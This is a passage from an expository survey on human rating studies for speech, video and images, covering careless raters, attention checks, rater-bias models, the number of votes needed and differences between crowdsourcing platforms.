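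Finally, some raters may simply prefer B. If 70% of raters favour A by 0.4 points and the other 30% favour B by a full point, B's average is 0.02 points higher even if no rater is careless. Real groups do disagree on single items. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the text comparisons where each group agreed internally, although the overall ranking of six models stayed the same.

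### Raters who always give the same score

Some careless raters give every item the same score. If a quarter of the ratings come from people who always answer 5, A averages 4.4 and B averages 4.1. The gap is 0.30, the same as with random clicks, but the variances are now 0.72 and 0.87. Their sum is almost the same as in the clean study, so checking the spread of the ratings would not reveal these raters.

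When raters judge each clip on several scales, such as naturalness and clarity, random clicking makes the scales look less correlated, while giving the same answer every time makes them look more correlated. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* describes both effects in questionnaires and warns that the combined result can be unpredictable.

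### Why ten ratings from one rater count for less than ten

The table above assumes independent ratings, as if a different person gave each one. In practice, a rater scores many clips, and whatever makes one score too high or too low, such as poor headphones or a generous reading of the scale, tends to affect that rater's other scores too.

Carelessness also makes scores from the same rater correlated. If each rater scores ten of A's clips and a quarter of the raters click at random throughout, the last term of the variance formula, e(1 − e)(m − 3)², is common to all of a rater's scores. This term is 0.27 out of a total variance of 1.37, so any two scores from the same rater have a correlation ρ of about 0.20. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of ratings by the design effect, which is 1 + (k − 1)ρ when each rater gives k ratings. Here the design effect is about 2.8, so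 300 ratings from 30 raters give about as precise an average as 108 independent ratings.

If each careless rater instead picked one score at random and gave it every time, the overall distribution of ratings would look the same, but ρ would be 0.56 and the 300 ratings would be only as informative as about 50 independent ones. Part of this error cancels out if the same people rate both systems, because a rater who always gives the same score adds the same amount to each.

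Ordinary differences between people are enough to make average scores less certain than the usual formula predicts. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated 113 of Google's listening tests, each with about 1,000 clips and one rating per clip. Between the original and the repeat, the MOS changed by 0.068 on average. The usual formula, which treats ratings as independent, predicted a change of only 0.024, too small by a factor of 2.83. For A/B tests, the prediction was too small by a factor of 1.67. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, 1,000 ratings in these MOS tests gave the same precision as very roughly 125 independent ones.

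Camp and colleagues then estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or drawing repeated random samples from the data. When they drew whole raters instead of single ratings, the predicted change was 0.069, which was almost exactly right. When they first shuffled the ratings between raters, the extra uncertainty nearly disappeared, so it came from real similarities among each person's scores.

Ignoring who gave which rating also makes differences between systems look more certain than they are. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equal) was 0.019 when they ignored who gave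 which rating and 0.045 when they kept each rater's answers together. On a set of social media comments, keeping each rater's answers together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 1,000 or 2,500 on seven of their eight measures. These were ratings of text, but the statistics work the same way for speech or video. The obvious remedy is to recruit more raters and give each one fewer clips.

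### What four attention checks can catch

Suppose a session contains four checks, each with five possible answers, and the researcher removes anyone who fails two or more. A random clicker passes each check with probability 0.2 and stays in the data by passing all four or exactly three:

0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.027.

A rater who pays attention half the time, and has a 0.2 chance of passing a check by luck the rest of the time, passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The table gives the chance of staying in the data under this rule and under a stricter one.

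| Rater | Passes one check | Kept if two failures mean removal | Kept if one failure means removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Attentive half the time | 60% | 48% | 13% |
| Attentive 80% of the time | 84% | 88% | 50% |
| Always attentive, but misreads one check in 20 | 95% | 99% | 81% |

Checks therefore remove nearly all the pure clickers but miss many people whose attention comes and goes. Suppose a panel of 1,000 has 700 fully attentive raters who never fail a check and 300 others split equally among the first three rows. Before any removal, 17% of the ratings are random. The two-failure rule cuts this to about 5%, and partly attentive raters produce 94% of the remaining random ratings. In the example of systems A and B, the number of independent ratings needed per system would fall from about 188 to 115.

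The stricter rule would remove more of the random ratings, but it would remove one in five of the honest raters who occasionally misread a check. It would also remove half of the people who were attentive 80% of the time, most of whose ratings were good.

The position of the checks also matters. A rater who listens carefully for the first half of the session and then clicks at random has a 36% chance of passing the two-failure rule if two of the four checks come in the second half, and always passes if all four come in the first half. All these calculations assume that people who miss a check are equally inattentive to the clips around it, which only experiments can confirm.

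### A simulated study with 15 random raters

Researchers who don't know which raters were careless can still check how well the whole panel agreed. Hoßfeld, Seufert and Naderi used simulated ratings in *On Inter-Rater Reliability for Crowdsourced QoE* (quality of experience) to find out which measures of agreement give a useful warning.

Each simulated study had 30 regular raters and 21 samples, with true scores spaced evenly from 1 to 5. Each rating was the true score plus the rater's bias and some random variation, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 5. Hoßfeld and colleagues call the size of the random variation the rater's uncertainty, and they tested a range of values. In one version, no rater was biased. In a second, each rater had an even chance of scoring half a point too high. In a third, each was equally likely to be half a point too high, half a point too low or unbiased. To test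 the effect of carelessness, they added 15 raters who chose every score at random. They ran 1,000 studies for each combination of settings and calculated six measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Reveals random raters? | Reveals biased raters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Spearman correlation | How similarly pairs of raters rank the samples | Yes | No |
| Average Kendall correlation | The same, by counting pairs of samples placed in the same order | Partly | No |
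| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Consistency of scores across raters | Yes, among the clearest | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Disagreement compared with chance | Yes, among the clearest | Barely |
| Fleiss' kappa | Exact matches beyond chance | Poorly | Only if uncertainty is very low |
| SOS parameter | Spread of the ratings in relation to the MOS | Partly | Barely |

All six measures also responded to uncertainty, so a poor value could mean either random raters or honest people who found the task hard. Hoßfeld and colleagues recommend the average Spearman correlation because it is easy to calculate and, unlike the version of the ICC they tested, does not require everyone to rate every sample. As a rule of thumb, they suggest revisiting a study if this average is below 0.75. A low value is a reason to improve the instructions or add checks, but it does not invalidate the results. By convention,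 a kappa above 0.61 means substantial agreement, but they point out that a study of this kind could reach that level only if the raters had very little uncertainty.

The average correlation reacts so strongly because each random rater affects every pair they belong to. With 15 random raters among 45, only 435 of the 990 possible pairs consist of two regular raters. Every other pair has an expected correlation of zero, so the expected average is at most 0.44, even if the regular raters agree perfectly. With perfect agreement among the regular raters, about 13% random raters would be enough to lower the expected average to 0.75.

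The threshold works better for the simulation than for many tests of generated media, because the simulated samples ranged from terrible to excellent. Raters with an uncertainty of half a point would correlate at more than 0.8 across that range. If all the samples had true scores between 3.5 and 4.5, as they might in a comparison of good speech generators, the same raters would correlate at less than 0.3. Hoßfeld and colleagues call their results preliminary and planned to test other rating distributions, designs in which people rate only some of the samples, and real data.

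### Estimating bias and inconsistency instead of removing people

An exclusion rule treats each rater as wholly good or wholly bad. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, describe an alternative that keeps everyone but gives some people less weight. In their model,

rating = true quality of the sample + rater's bias + rater's inconsistency × random noise.

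Bias is how far a person tends to score above or below the others, and inconsistency is how much the person's scores vary once the bias is gone. A computer estimates all of these together in repeated passes:

1. It starts with the ordinary MOS of each sample and takes each rater's average distance from it as the bias.
2. It subtracts the bias and measures how widely the rater's remaining errors scatter, which gives the inconsistency.
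3. It recalculates each sample's quality as a weighted average of the corrected scores, with each rater's weight equal to 1 divided by the inconsistency squared.
4. It updates the biases and repeats from step 2 until the numbers settle.

A rater with an inconsistency of 1.5 therefore counts about a sixth as much as one with 0.6. This suits people who stop paying attention for part of a session, since the model still uses some of the information in their answers. An earlier version of the model, in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016), also estimated how ambiguous each video was, but Li and colleagues dropped that estimate to make the calculation faster and more stable.

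They compared the model with a rejection rule from the ITU standard BT.500 on a Netflix dataset in which a software fault had scrambled four people's scores. The rule removes a rater only if at least 5% of their scores are extreme and the extremes are fairly evenly divided between high and low. It removed three of the four but missed the fourth, whose extreme scores were too lopsided. The model gave all four a high inconsistency. In a crowdsourced Netflix test with 1,859 videos and about 290 votes on each, the model's estimates also changed less than those of the ITU methods when only a random tenth of the data was used.

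Stable estimates can still be inaccurate. Saupe (2025), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, simulated 250 studies with known true scores, each with 20 images, 30 regular raters and five who rated at random. A rule from another ITU standard, P.910, removes people one at a time if their correlation with the average is below 0.75. It gave the most stable results when the random raters were added, but it wrongly rejected many reliable raters, and its typical error of 0.287 points was the largest of the seven methods. The bias-and-inconsistency model had an error of 0.124, close to the 0.115 for a plain average without random raters.

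The model's advantage may be smaller than this suggests. A simpler BT.500 rule, which sets its correlation threshold from the data, had an error of 0.129. Saupe also generated the regular ratings from the same kind of bias-and-inconsistency model as the one being tested, which probably favoured that model.

A more basic limitation is that the model cannot tell a careless rater from one who perceives more than the others. In the earlier example of four invented raters, raters 1 and 2 had poor speakers, rater 3 had good headphones and rater 4 clicked at random. With the first week's scores, the model's first pass gives an inconsistency of 0.62 for raters 1 and 2, 0.72 for rater 3 and 1.36 for rater 4. It rightly gives rater 4 only a fifth of rater 1's weight. But raters 1 and 2 agree perfectly, so the quality estimates move towards their scores. On the second pass, the weight of rater 3, who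 was closest to the laboratory panel, falls from about 76% of rater 1's to 22%. Four raters and four clips are far too few for real use, but in a larger panel, many raters with poor speakers could outvote a few with good ones in the same way.

The model also cannot detect a bias that everyone shares, because it measures each person only against the others. Li and colleagues therefore make the biases add up to zero. If the whole panel scores half a point too high, the estimates will also be half a point too high.

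Researchers still use the method. *GameScope* (2026), a collection of gaming videos for testing quality predictors, applied it to 150,874 ratings, an average of 37 per video.

### How many votes are enough

Naderi, Hoßfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity*, tested how much extra votes improve real crowdsourced scores. They took three sets of speech recordings that already had laboratory ratings and had online raters score each set on a different platform. After removing ratings that failed their checks, they randomly drew between 10 and 200 votes for each "condition" (one kind of damage to the speech, represented by several recordings). They then calculated the MOS and compared it with the laboratory's, repeating each draw 250 times.

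In the curve Naderi and colleagues fitted to the first dataset, the correlation with laboratory scores rose from about 0.94 with 10 votes to 0.97 with 60, and then hardly changed. The other measures also levelled off at around 60 to 100 votes. The 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values for a mean opinion score, was less than 0.4 points wide with more than 60 votes, but getting it below 0.3 took at least 115. They recommend at least 60 votes per condition. For video, Naderi and Cutler found that the curves flattened earlier, at about 40 valid votes per clip.

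Part of the flattening comes from the method. Two of the three speech datasets had only slightly more than 100 votes per condition, so a draw of 200 had to repeat many of them and couldn't show the effect of adding votes from another 100 people.

Extra votes also cannot remove an error that most of the raters share. In the first dataset, the typical difference between online and laboratory scores levelled off at 0.48 points, because the online scores were shifted and stretched relative to the laboratory's. Linear rescaling reduced the difference to about 0.17. In the second dataset, the correlation between online and laboratory scores never rose much above 0.89. Naderi and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that the recordings were in German with a Swiss pronunciation and the laboratory listeners were Swiss, whereas 90.6% of the online raters were from Germany.

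In the three datasets, a rater's scores correlated on average at 0.75 to 0.79 with the mean of everyone else's. People match an average better than they match one another, so the correlation between pairs of raters was probably around 0.6, which would put all three studies below the 0.75 threshold. Yet their scores correlated with the laboratory's at 0.89 to 0.97. A low average correlation between raters is therefore a reason to look more closely at a study, but not to discard it.

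With 60 votes per system, the gap between A and B would be only about 2.4 times its standard error instead of the required three, even if the votes were independent and no raters were careless. Smaller gaps need far more votes, because halving the gap quadruples the number of ratings needed. With a variance of 0.8 and no careless raters, two systems 0.1 points apart would need 1,440 independent ratings each to reach the three standard errors that A and B reached with 90.

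## Experiments on whether attention checks improve ratings

Attention checks can improve ratings in two ways. They can identify raters whose scores the researcher should remove, and they can make people work more carefully, because anyone who notices a check knows that somebody is looking at the answers. Researchers need to compare groups that did and did not face checks to measure the effect on behaviour, and compare one study's scores with and without the raters who failed to measure the effect of removal.

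### A reminder in the middle of a clip

In *Effect of Trapping Questions on the Reliability of Speech Quality Judgments*, Naderi, Polzehl and colleagues (2015) tested how attention checks affect raters' behaviour. They used 200 German speech recordings with 50 kinds of damage, such as noise, clipping and lost data. Each recording already had 24 laboratory ratings. They had 179 raters score the recordings on Crowdee, a mobile crowdsourcing platform in Berlin, which assigned each rater to one of four groups. Each job had five clips to rate, and in three of the groups it also had an extra clip containing a trap.

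| Trap | Rank correlation with laboratory | Typical error (points) | Responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.426 | – |
| A voice interrupts, stresses the value of careful work and names an answer to select | 0.909 | 0.375 | 2 |
| The clip contains animal sounds, and the rater names them straight away | 0.897 | 0.411 | 1 |
| The clip contains animal sounds, and the rater names them at the end of the job | 0.909 | 0.390 | 46 |

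The spoken message reduced the typical error by 12%. The researchers rejected only two responses in that group, so removing them cannot explain much of the gain. More likely, people who heard the message listened more carefully.

The gain could also be partly luck, since there were only about 45 raters per group. Naderi and colleagues counted how many of the 50 kinds of damage had overlapping confidence intervals for the online and laboratory averages. They found 27 without a trap and 35 with the message, and report the difference as significant (p = 0.023). However, their test treats the 27 as a fixed number with no chance error. An ordinary comparison of 35 out of 50 with 27 out of 50 gives a p-value of about 0.10. Neither test is ideal, because both groups rated the same 50 kinds of damage. On the other hand, the four typical errors came out in the order the researchers had predicted,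 which would happen by chance one time in 24.

It is also unclear why the message worked. Naderi and colleagues suggest that it made raters feel valued, but it also showed them that someone was checking. A group that heard the same interruption without the appeal for careful work would have helped to separate these explanations. Naderi, Wechsung and Möller (2015), in *Effect of being observed on the reliability of responses*, favour the explanation that raters respond to being checked. They compared two crowdsourcing studies that each contained a hidden reliability check, only one of which also had a check that raters could notice. Answers were more consistent in that study, although the two may have differed in other ways.

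Crowdee was new at the time, and its raters were mainly students, many of whom had taken part in laboratory studies. Naderi and colleagues thought these raters might not yet have had much motivation to cheat, and expected traps to have a larger effect on raters with more crowdsourcing experience.

### Submissions that passed and submissions that failed

The 2020 trials of the P.808 software provide evidence on how well checks identify bad data. Naderi and Cutler split the submissions from their five runs into those that passed each filter and those that failed it. They then calculated the noise-removal systems' scores from each group and measured how consistent those scores were from day to day.

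| Filter | ICC of MOS, passed | ICC of MOS, failed | Correlation between runs, passed | Correlation between runs, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question | 0.705 | 0.063 | 0.995 | 0.824 |
| Environment test | 0.685 | 0.451 | 0.994 | 0.855 |
| Headset detected | 0.588 | 0.605 | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| All filters together | 0.719 | 0.286 | 0.994 | 0.893 |

The gold question separated the groups most sharply, and detecting a headset made no clear difference. But even among people who failed the gold question, scores correlated at 0.824 between runs. Purely random clicking would not produce such a correlation, so some of these people must have been judging the clips.

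Part of the gap in reliability probably comes from group size. Only about one submission in nine failed, so the failing groups were much smaller than the passing ones, and a small group's averages vary more from day to day even if every rater is careful. If the systems' true scores have a variance of 0.03 and single ratings have a variance of 1, then 600 independent ratings per system each day would give an ICC of 0.03/(0.03 + 1/600), or 0.95. With 60 ratings it would be 0.64, and with 20 it would be 0.38. Naderi and Cutler warn that the ratio of failed to passed submissions also differed between filters, so readers cannot tell the exact effect of each filter from the table.

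The table also compares passing submissions with failing ones, not with the full data. So few submissions failed that including them might barely change the averages. A large gap between the groups therefore doesn't mean that removing the failures made the final scores much better.

The trapping question is missing from the table because only eight submissions failed it across all five runs, too few for meaningful scores. Raters had already met a sample trap during training, which greatly reduced later failures. Naderi and Cutler argue that a trap can still be useful when almost nobody fails it, because its presence encourages careful work. Their video software also includes a trapping clip in the training, and anyone who answers it wrongly has to watch it again. Such training may lead to few failures because it keeps people attentive throughout the session, or only because it teaches them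 to expect the trap.

### What happens when researchers remove the failures

Zequeira Jiménez, Fernández Gallardo and Möller (2018), in *Outliers Detection vs. Control Questions to Ensure Reliable Results in Crowdsourcing*, directly tested the effect of removing unreliable ratings, using the same 200 recordings as the Crowdee experiment. Their 53 raters, recruited on another German platform, gave 4,840 ratings. With all the ratings included, the rank correlation with the laboratory scores was 0.864. Removing 320 ratings from three raters the checks had marked as unreliable lowered it to 0.862, and a stricter version that removed 780 ratings lowered it to 0.854. Combining the trapping questions with a search for outliers gave the highest correlation, but it was still only 0.868. This removed 1,546 ratings, almost a third of the data, and slightly increased the typical error.

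All of these raters had faced the trapping questions, so any resulting improvement in their behaviour was already in the full data. Together with the Crowdee result, this suggests that trapping questions may improve ratings more by changing how raters behave than by identifying people to remove, at least on platforms where few raters cheat.

*Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) tested on a much larger scale whether removing participants who fail checks changes the results, using 66 survey experiments with 194,433 participants. The checks came after the experimental part, so they could not have influenced it. Although 40% of participants failed, dropping them raised the average effect only from 0.05 to 0.06. The number of significant effects stayed at 57, with two gained and two lost. Those who failed showed a smaller average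 effect of 0.02, but 22 effects were still significant among them, so many of them had clearly paid some attention.

Effects were larger among people who passed a check that plainly told them to select a particular answer than among those who failed it. There was no such difference for a subtler check, which hid the instruction at the end of a long paragraph. Removing people who fail checks may matter more in media studies than in surveys, because someone who skims a survey question can still get the gist, while someone who ignores a clip has no basis for a score.

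### Screening in stages

Researchers can screen raters before most of the work begins instead of removing bad ratings at the end. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Audio-Visual Quality Assessment Dataset via Crowdsourcing*, which collected ratings of the picture and sound in YouTube videos. They chose this approach after conventional filters missed a large share of the unreliable submissions in a pilot study. Many of these submissions consisted of random scores around the middle of the scale.

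They then wrote a new rule, under which they accepted a submission only if its scores had a rank correlation above 0.5 with the group's scores and a standard deviation above 0.5. Someone choosing scores at random for 30 videos would reach that correlation about once in 400 attempts. Yang and colleagues applied the rule in three stages on Mechanical Turk, where every rater already had more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97%.

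| Stage | Who rated | Videos | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 286 people | 120, to establish reference scores | 38.1% |
| Qualification | 1,952 new people, of whom 1,051 qualified | 30 each, from the pretest | 49.1% |
| Main study | 580 qualified people | The other 1,500 | 67.4% |

The rise from 38.1% to 67.4% is partly circular. The rule defines a reliable rater as one who agrees with the group, and people selected for agreeing with the group will probably agree with it again. The result shows that agreement carried over to new videos, which makes staged screening a sensible way to save money. It doesn't show that the scores became more accurate, because there was no independent standard, such as a laboratory panel, to compare them with. The rule could also reject an attentive person who cares far more about sound than picture. It still rejected about a third of submissions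 from raters who had already qualified.

### Screening every hour

Researchers can also repeat the screening, as the P.808 software does with its environment test. In *ASR Ensembling for Phoneme Intelligibility Evaluation of Speech Anonymizers* (2026), Ménestrel, Möller and colleagues required raters to pass the screening again every hour. The screening included a headphone test that used a pitch people can hear only when each ear receives its own channel. In the main task, raters heard a word and chose which of two similar words it was, such as "back" or "bag". The recordings included clean speech, a synthetic voice and the output of four programs that disguise a speaker's identity.

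Of the 188 people who took part, 127 passed the screening and 102 went on to rate. The researchers excluded the three who failed the trapping questions. To measure reliability, they repeatedly split the ratings into random halves, compared the two sets of scores and corrected for each half having fewer ratings than the full set. The average reliability for individual recordings was 0.81, which is good for about eight ratings per recording.

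Unlike an opinion rating, this task has right answers, so it also puts an upper limit on how often raters guessed. The intelligibility score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, which means guessing scores zero on average. Clean speech scored 91.8%. Even if every wrong answer was a guess, only about 8% of the answers to clean recordings could have been guesses.

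These results are encouraging, but they don't show that repeating the screening helped, because Ménestrel and colleagues had no comparison group that took it only once. A job lasted 97 seconds on average and nobody could do more than eight, so a rater who worked without breaks would finish in about 13 minutes. The hourly rule would mainly affect people who took a long break and came back.

### Whether checks make raters suspicious

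Attention checks might also change raters' behaviour for the worse. In *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, Hauser and Schwarz (2015) had people answer a trick attention check either before or after a set of reasoning problems. Those who answered the check first did better on the problems, apparently because they were on the lookout for tricks. A media rater in this frame of mind might look for small faults that an ordinary audience would ignore, and so give lower scores.

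Later experiments found less evidence that attention checks change people's answers on rating scales. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity*, randomly assigned 816 people in two studies to answer questions about their conduct at work with or without attention checks. On a seven-point scale, the averages were 5.64 with checks and 5.54 without in the study that used simple instructions as checks, and 5.33 and 5.29 in the study that used a longer trick question. Neither difference was significant. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, also found that the context of a question swayed people just as much when they had already seen a check as when they had not.

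These were all questionnaires, but the Crowdee experiment provides some evidence on sound. Its traps don't seem to have lowered the scores. Without a trap, raters' averages fell clearly below the laboratory's for 17 of the 50 kinds of damage, compared with 13 with the spoken message and 16 and 17 with the animal sounds.

### Passing a check without judging the samples

Raters can learn to pass attention checks without doing the task. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) invited 26 raters with suspicious records to a video quality test. Fifteen of them passed the usual gold questions but failed a redesigned version that they could pass only by judging the picture.

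Redesigning the gold questions had a large effect on the scores. In a follow-up study, raters compared videos with copies whose compression should have been practically invisible, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). With the original gold questions, the copies scored almost two points below zero, no better than with no gold questions. With the redesigned questions, they scored close to zero, as expected. Naderi and Cutler rejected 38.8% of submissions based on the new questions. They had also hidden a separate set of gold questions that played no part in the rejections, and accepted raters passed these 97.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the raters who passed the redesigned check were actually judging the videos.

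Attention checks that tell raters which answer to give have a different weakness. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, raters compared two voices, and in four of the trials one voice told them to choose it. Anyone who listens and understands English can pass these trials, including a person who can't hear the difference between a natural voice and a slightly robotic one.

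The same problem arises with text. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop* (2026) had people label German TikTok comments, including whether they portrayed immigrants negatively. One rater passed the attention checks but hardly agreed with the others on that question (kappa 0.13), and the researchers excluded them. The checks could not show whether this rater was careless between checks or had a different idea of what counts as negative.

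Checks that depend on reading can also remove the wrong people. Rettig and Blom (2024) studied how attentively survey participants read a text, and they warn that removing inattentive participants is likely to bias the sample. They recommend shorter questions that people of different backgrounds and abilities will read properly. In a media study, a long written check could similarly exclude people who see and hear well but read slowly.

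Using several attention checks helps only if they don't all misclassify the same people. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, re-examined a survey with four instructed-answer checks. Between 69% and 81% of people passed each one, and the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47, so passing one was a poor guide to passing another. Nakamura and Imai show that three imperfect checks are enough to estimate the share of attentive people if the checks' errors are unrelated. Three spoken instructions in English would not meet this condition if some raters had poor English, because those raters would tend to fail all three.

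### Checks for generated media

The Crowdee and P.808 experiments used speech that had passed through a telephone network or noise-removal software. Some of their findings should also apply to generated media, because the effect of a reminder to work carefully doesn't depend on what is wrong with the clips. A noisy room can also hide a glitch in a synthetic voice as easily as a fault on a phone line.

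Attention checks may help by a different amount when raters score AI-generated speech, because good speech generators differ less from one another than the damaged recordings in these experiments did. Gold questions are the hardest check to transfer, since a rater who notices hiss in a clip might not notice a flat tone of voice.

Researchers can build attention checks around the quality they are measuring. *SpeechOp* (2025), which tests a system for generating and editing speech, had raters compare generated clips with a recording of the target speaker. Four of the 30 samples were hidden tests, which paired either recordings of two different real people or two identical recordings. The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who scored the different people's voices above 3 out of 5 for similarity, or the identical recordings below 4.

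These tests are closer to the real task than a spoken instruction is, but they can still reject honest raters. Two different speakers may sound alike to someone with a poor ear for voices. A rater might reasonably give the identical pair a 3 for quality because the original recording was mediocre.

None of these studies of generated speech compared raters who faced checks with raters who did not. Such an experiment would need a way to tell which group rated better, but generated clips rarely have trusted laboratory scores to compare against. Researchers could use Naderi and Cutler's method from video and hide extra gold clips in both groups' sessions, using them only to measure accuracy, not to remove raters.

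## The same samples scored by different groups of workers

Researchers can find out how much the choice of raters matters by giving the same clips to several groups and comparing the results. This works even when there are no trusted scores to show which group is right.

### Two platforms and an expert panel

A speech codec is software that compresses a voice for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end. Lechler, Moradi and Balic tested two AI-based codecs and two conventional ones in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025). In-house experts, raters on Prolific and raters on Mechanical Turk all scored the same 40 short English recordings. The researchers ran each online test twice, several months apart.

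Online raters needed a success rate above 97% and at least 100 completed tasks. On Prolific they also had to speak English as their first language and report no hearing difficulties or cochlear implant, which the Mechanical Turk test did not require. All online raters then took the digit hearing test from the P.808 software and had three attempts to pass a practice question, which required them to score the reference highest and the anchor lowest, and give nothing a zero.

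After the main test, the researchers removed anyone who failed more than 20% of the questions in a block. A rater failed a question by scoring the anchor above the hidden reference or by giving everything except the anchor the same score. The researchers then removed individual scores that were unusually far from the rest.

| Groups compared | Correlation of scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
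| Experts and Prolific (both runs) | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Experts and Mechanical Turk (first run, second run) | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Prolific, first run and second run | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Mechanical Turk, first run and second run | 0.99 | 0.94 |

All three groups ranked the codecs in the same order. The Prolific averages were close to the experts', but the Mechanical Turk scores were crowded near the top of the scale (a ceiling effect). The Mechanical Turk averages differed most from the experts' for codecs of medium quality.

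The two Mechanical Turk runs matched each other almost perfectly, so chance does not explain why their scores differed from the experts'. The exclusion rule could easily miss a shared habit of scoring high. A rater who recognises the reference and the anchor and scores everything else around 90 would pass as long as the scores varied slightly.

The platform may not have caused the difference, because only the Prolific raters had to meet the language and hearing filters. Stable results required about 15 ratings per clip on Prolific and 25 on Mechanical Turk, but the experts provided only four to six. With so few expert ratings, even an ideal online panel would not have matched the experts perfectly. This does not explain why Prolific came closer, because both platforms were compared with the same expert scores.

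A developer could have used either platform to find the best codec, but would have needed Prolific, at least with these filters, to get scores comparable to an expert panel's.

### Three speech generators in eight settings

Two years earlier, Chiang and colleagues had found much less agreement between groups. They tested three text-to-speech systems, FastSpeech2, Tacotron2 and VITS, all now old. Each system read the same 50 sentences, and the test included human recordings of them. Every clip got nine ratings, so each average below comes from 450 ratings, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.1. Except in the first row, the Mechanical Turk raters all had an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 1,000 approved tasks.

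| Raters | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, no filter | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Mechanical Turk, approval filter | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| The same, plus a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Mechanical Turk, USA | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| Mechanical Turk, UK | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| Mechanical Turk, India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
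| Prolific, USA | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| Students at the researchers' university | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 |

Raters chosen only by their approval record gave human speech and the text-to-speech model VITS the same score, 3.74. Chiang and colleagues then tested 90 raters with the same approval record on ten pairs of clips, each with one human and one synthetic voice. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human voice. The 29 who preferred it in more than seven pairs then rated the same samples as the first group, and scored human speech at 4.16 and VITS at 3.96.

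This selection partly determines the result, because a panel chosen for preferring human recordings will probably score them higher. The 29 raters also separated the three systems far more clearly than the unselected raters did. This is better evidence that they could hear differences the others missed, because the test never compared one synthetic voice with another. Luck explains only a few of the passes, since about five out of 90 people would get more than seven pairs right by guessing.

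### How much of the reordering is real

Chiang and colleagues' rankings of three systems differ only in the order of FastSpeech2 and Tacotron2, as VITS came first in every row of the table. FastSpeech2 scored higher than Tacotron2 in just two settings, by 0.08 and 0.09 points, which is within the margin of error. Tacotron2 had clear leads of 0.34 points among raters who passed the listening test and 0.23 among UK raters. The table therefore shows that some groups hear a difference that others miss, but it gives little reason to think that any group preferred FastSpeech2.

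VITS lost first place only in a separate set of four Prolific tests, in which Chiang and colleagues varied the instructions. One of these was almost a repeat of the earlier Prolific test. It used the same question as the tests in the table and also recruited people in the US, but only those whose first language was English. Using different people was enough to change the winner, and Tacotron2 came first with 3.23 to VITS's 3.14.

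Small panels make such changes more likely. Each Prolific test had only nine raters, each of whom scored all 200 clips, while the US test on Mechanical Turk had 90. The published margins of error seem to be calculated as if every rating were independent. If the scores each person gave a system had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the 450 ratings from nine people would be only as informative as about 42 independent ones, and the margin would be 0.36 points instead of 0.11. Comparisons between systems are less affected because the same nine people rated them all.

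The instructions may also affect scores a great deal. VITS scored 3.98 when raters judged only distortion, and 2.95 when Chiang and colleagues told them to consider fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise. A different group of nine people took each test, so some of this difference may again come from the raters.

Other differences are too large to be due to chance. UK raters gave FastSpeech2 an average of 2.64 and US raters gave it 3.73, but both groups scored human speech about the same, so the UK raters were not simply harsher. Random clicking could explain why the US group's averages were so close together, but it would put them near 3, and they were all between 3.7 and 3.9. Carelessness could explain the US scores only if almost nine in ten ratings were unrelated to the clip and averaged about 3.9, while the rest matched the UK group's.

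Chiang and colleagues suggest that Americans may tolerate unnatural speech better, that English differs between countries, or that people in different countries use different headphones. Raters can miss one distinction and still be paying attention. The Indian raters scored VITS about the same as human speech, but they scored it about half a point above the two other systems, so many of them must have been listening.

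### Real and generated images under four filters

Otani and colleagues compared Mechanical Turk filters using 100 photographs and 100 images generated by Stable Diffusion. Three raters judged how real each image looked and how well it matched its caption. The researchers posted the task with four combinations of filters on the same day. All raters had to be adults willing to see potentially offensive content. The table gives the results for realism, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

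| Additional filters | Agreement | Generated images | Photographs | Gap | Typical time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 tasks, approval of at least 99% | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 | 0.97 | 12 seconds |
| The same, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 | 1.60 | 16 seconds |
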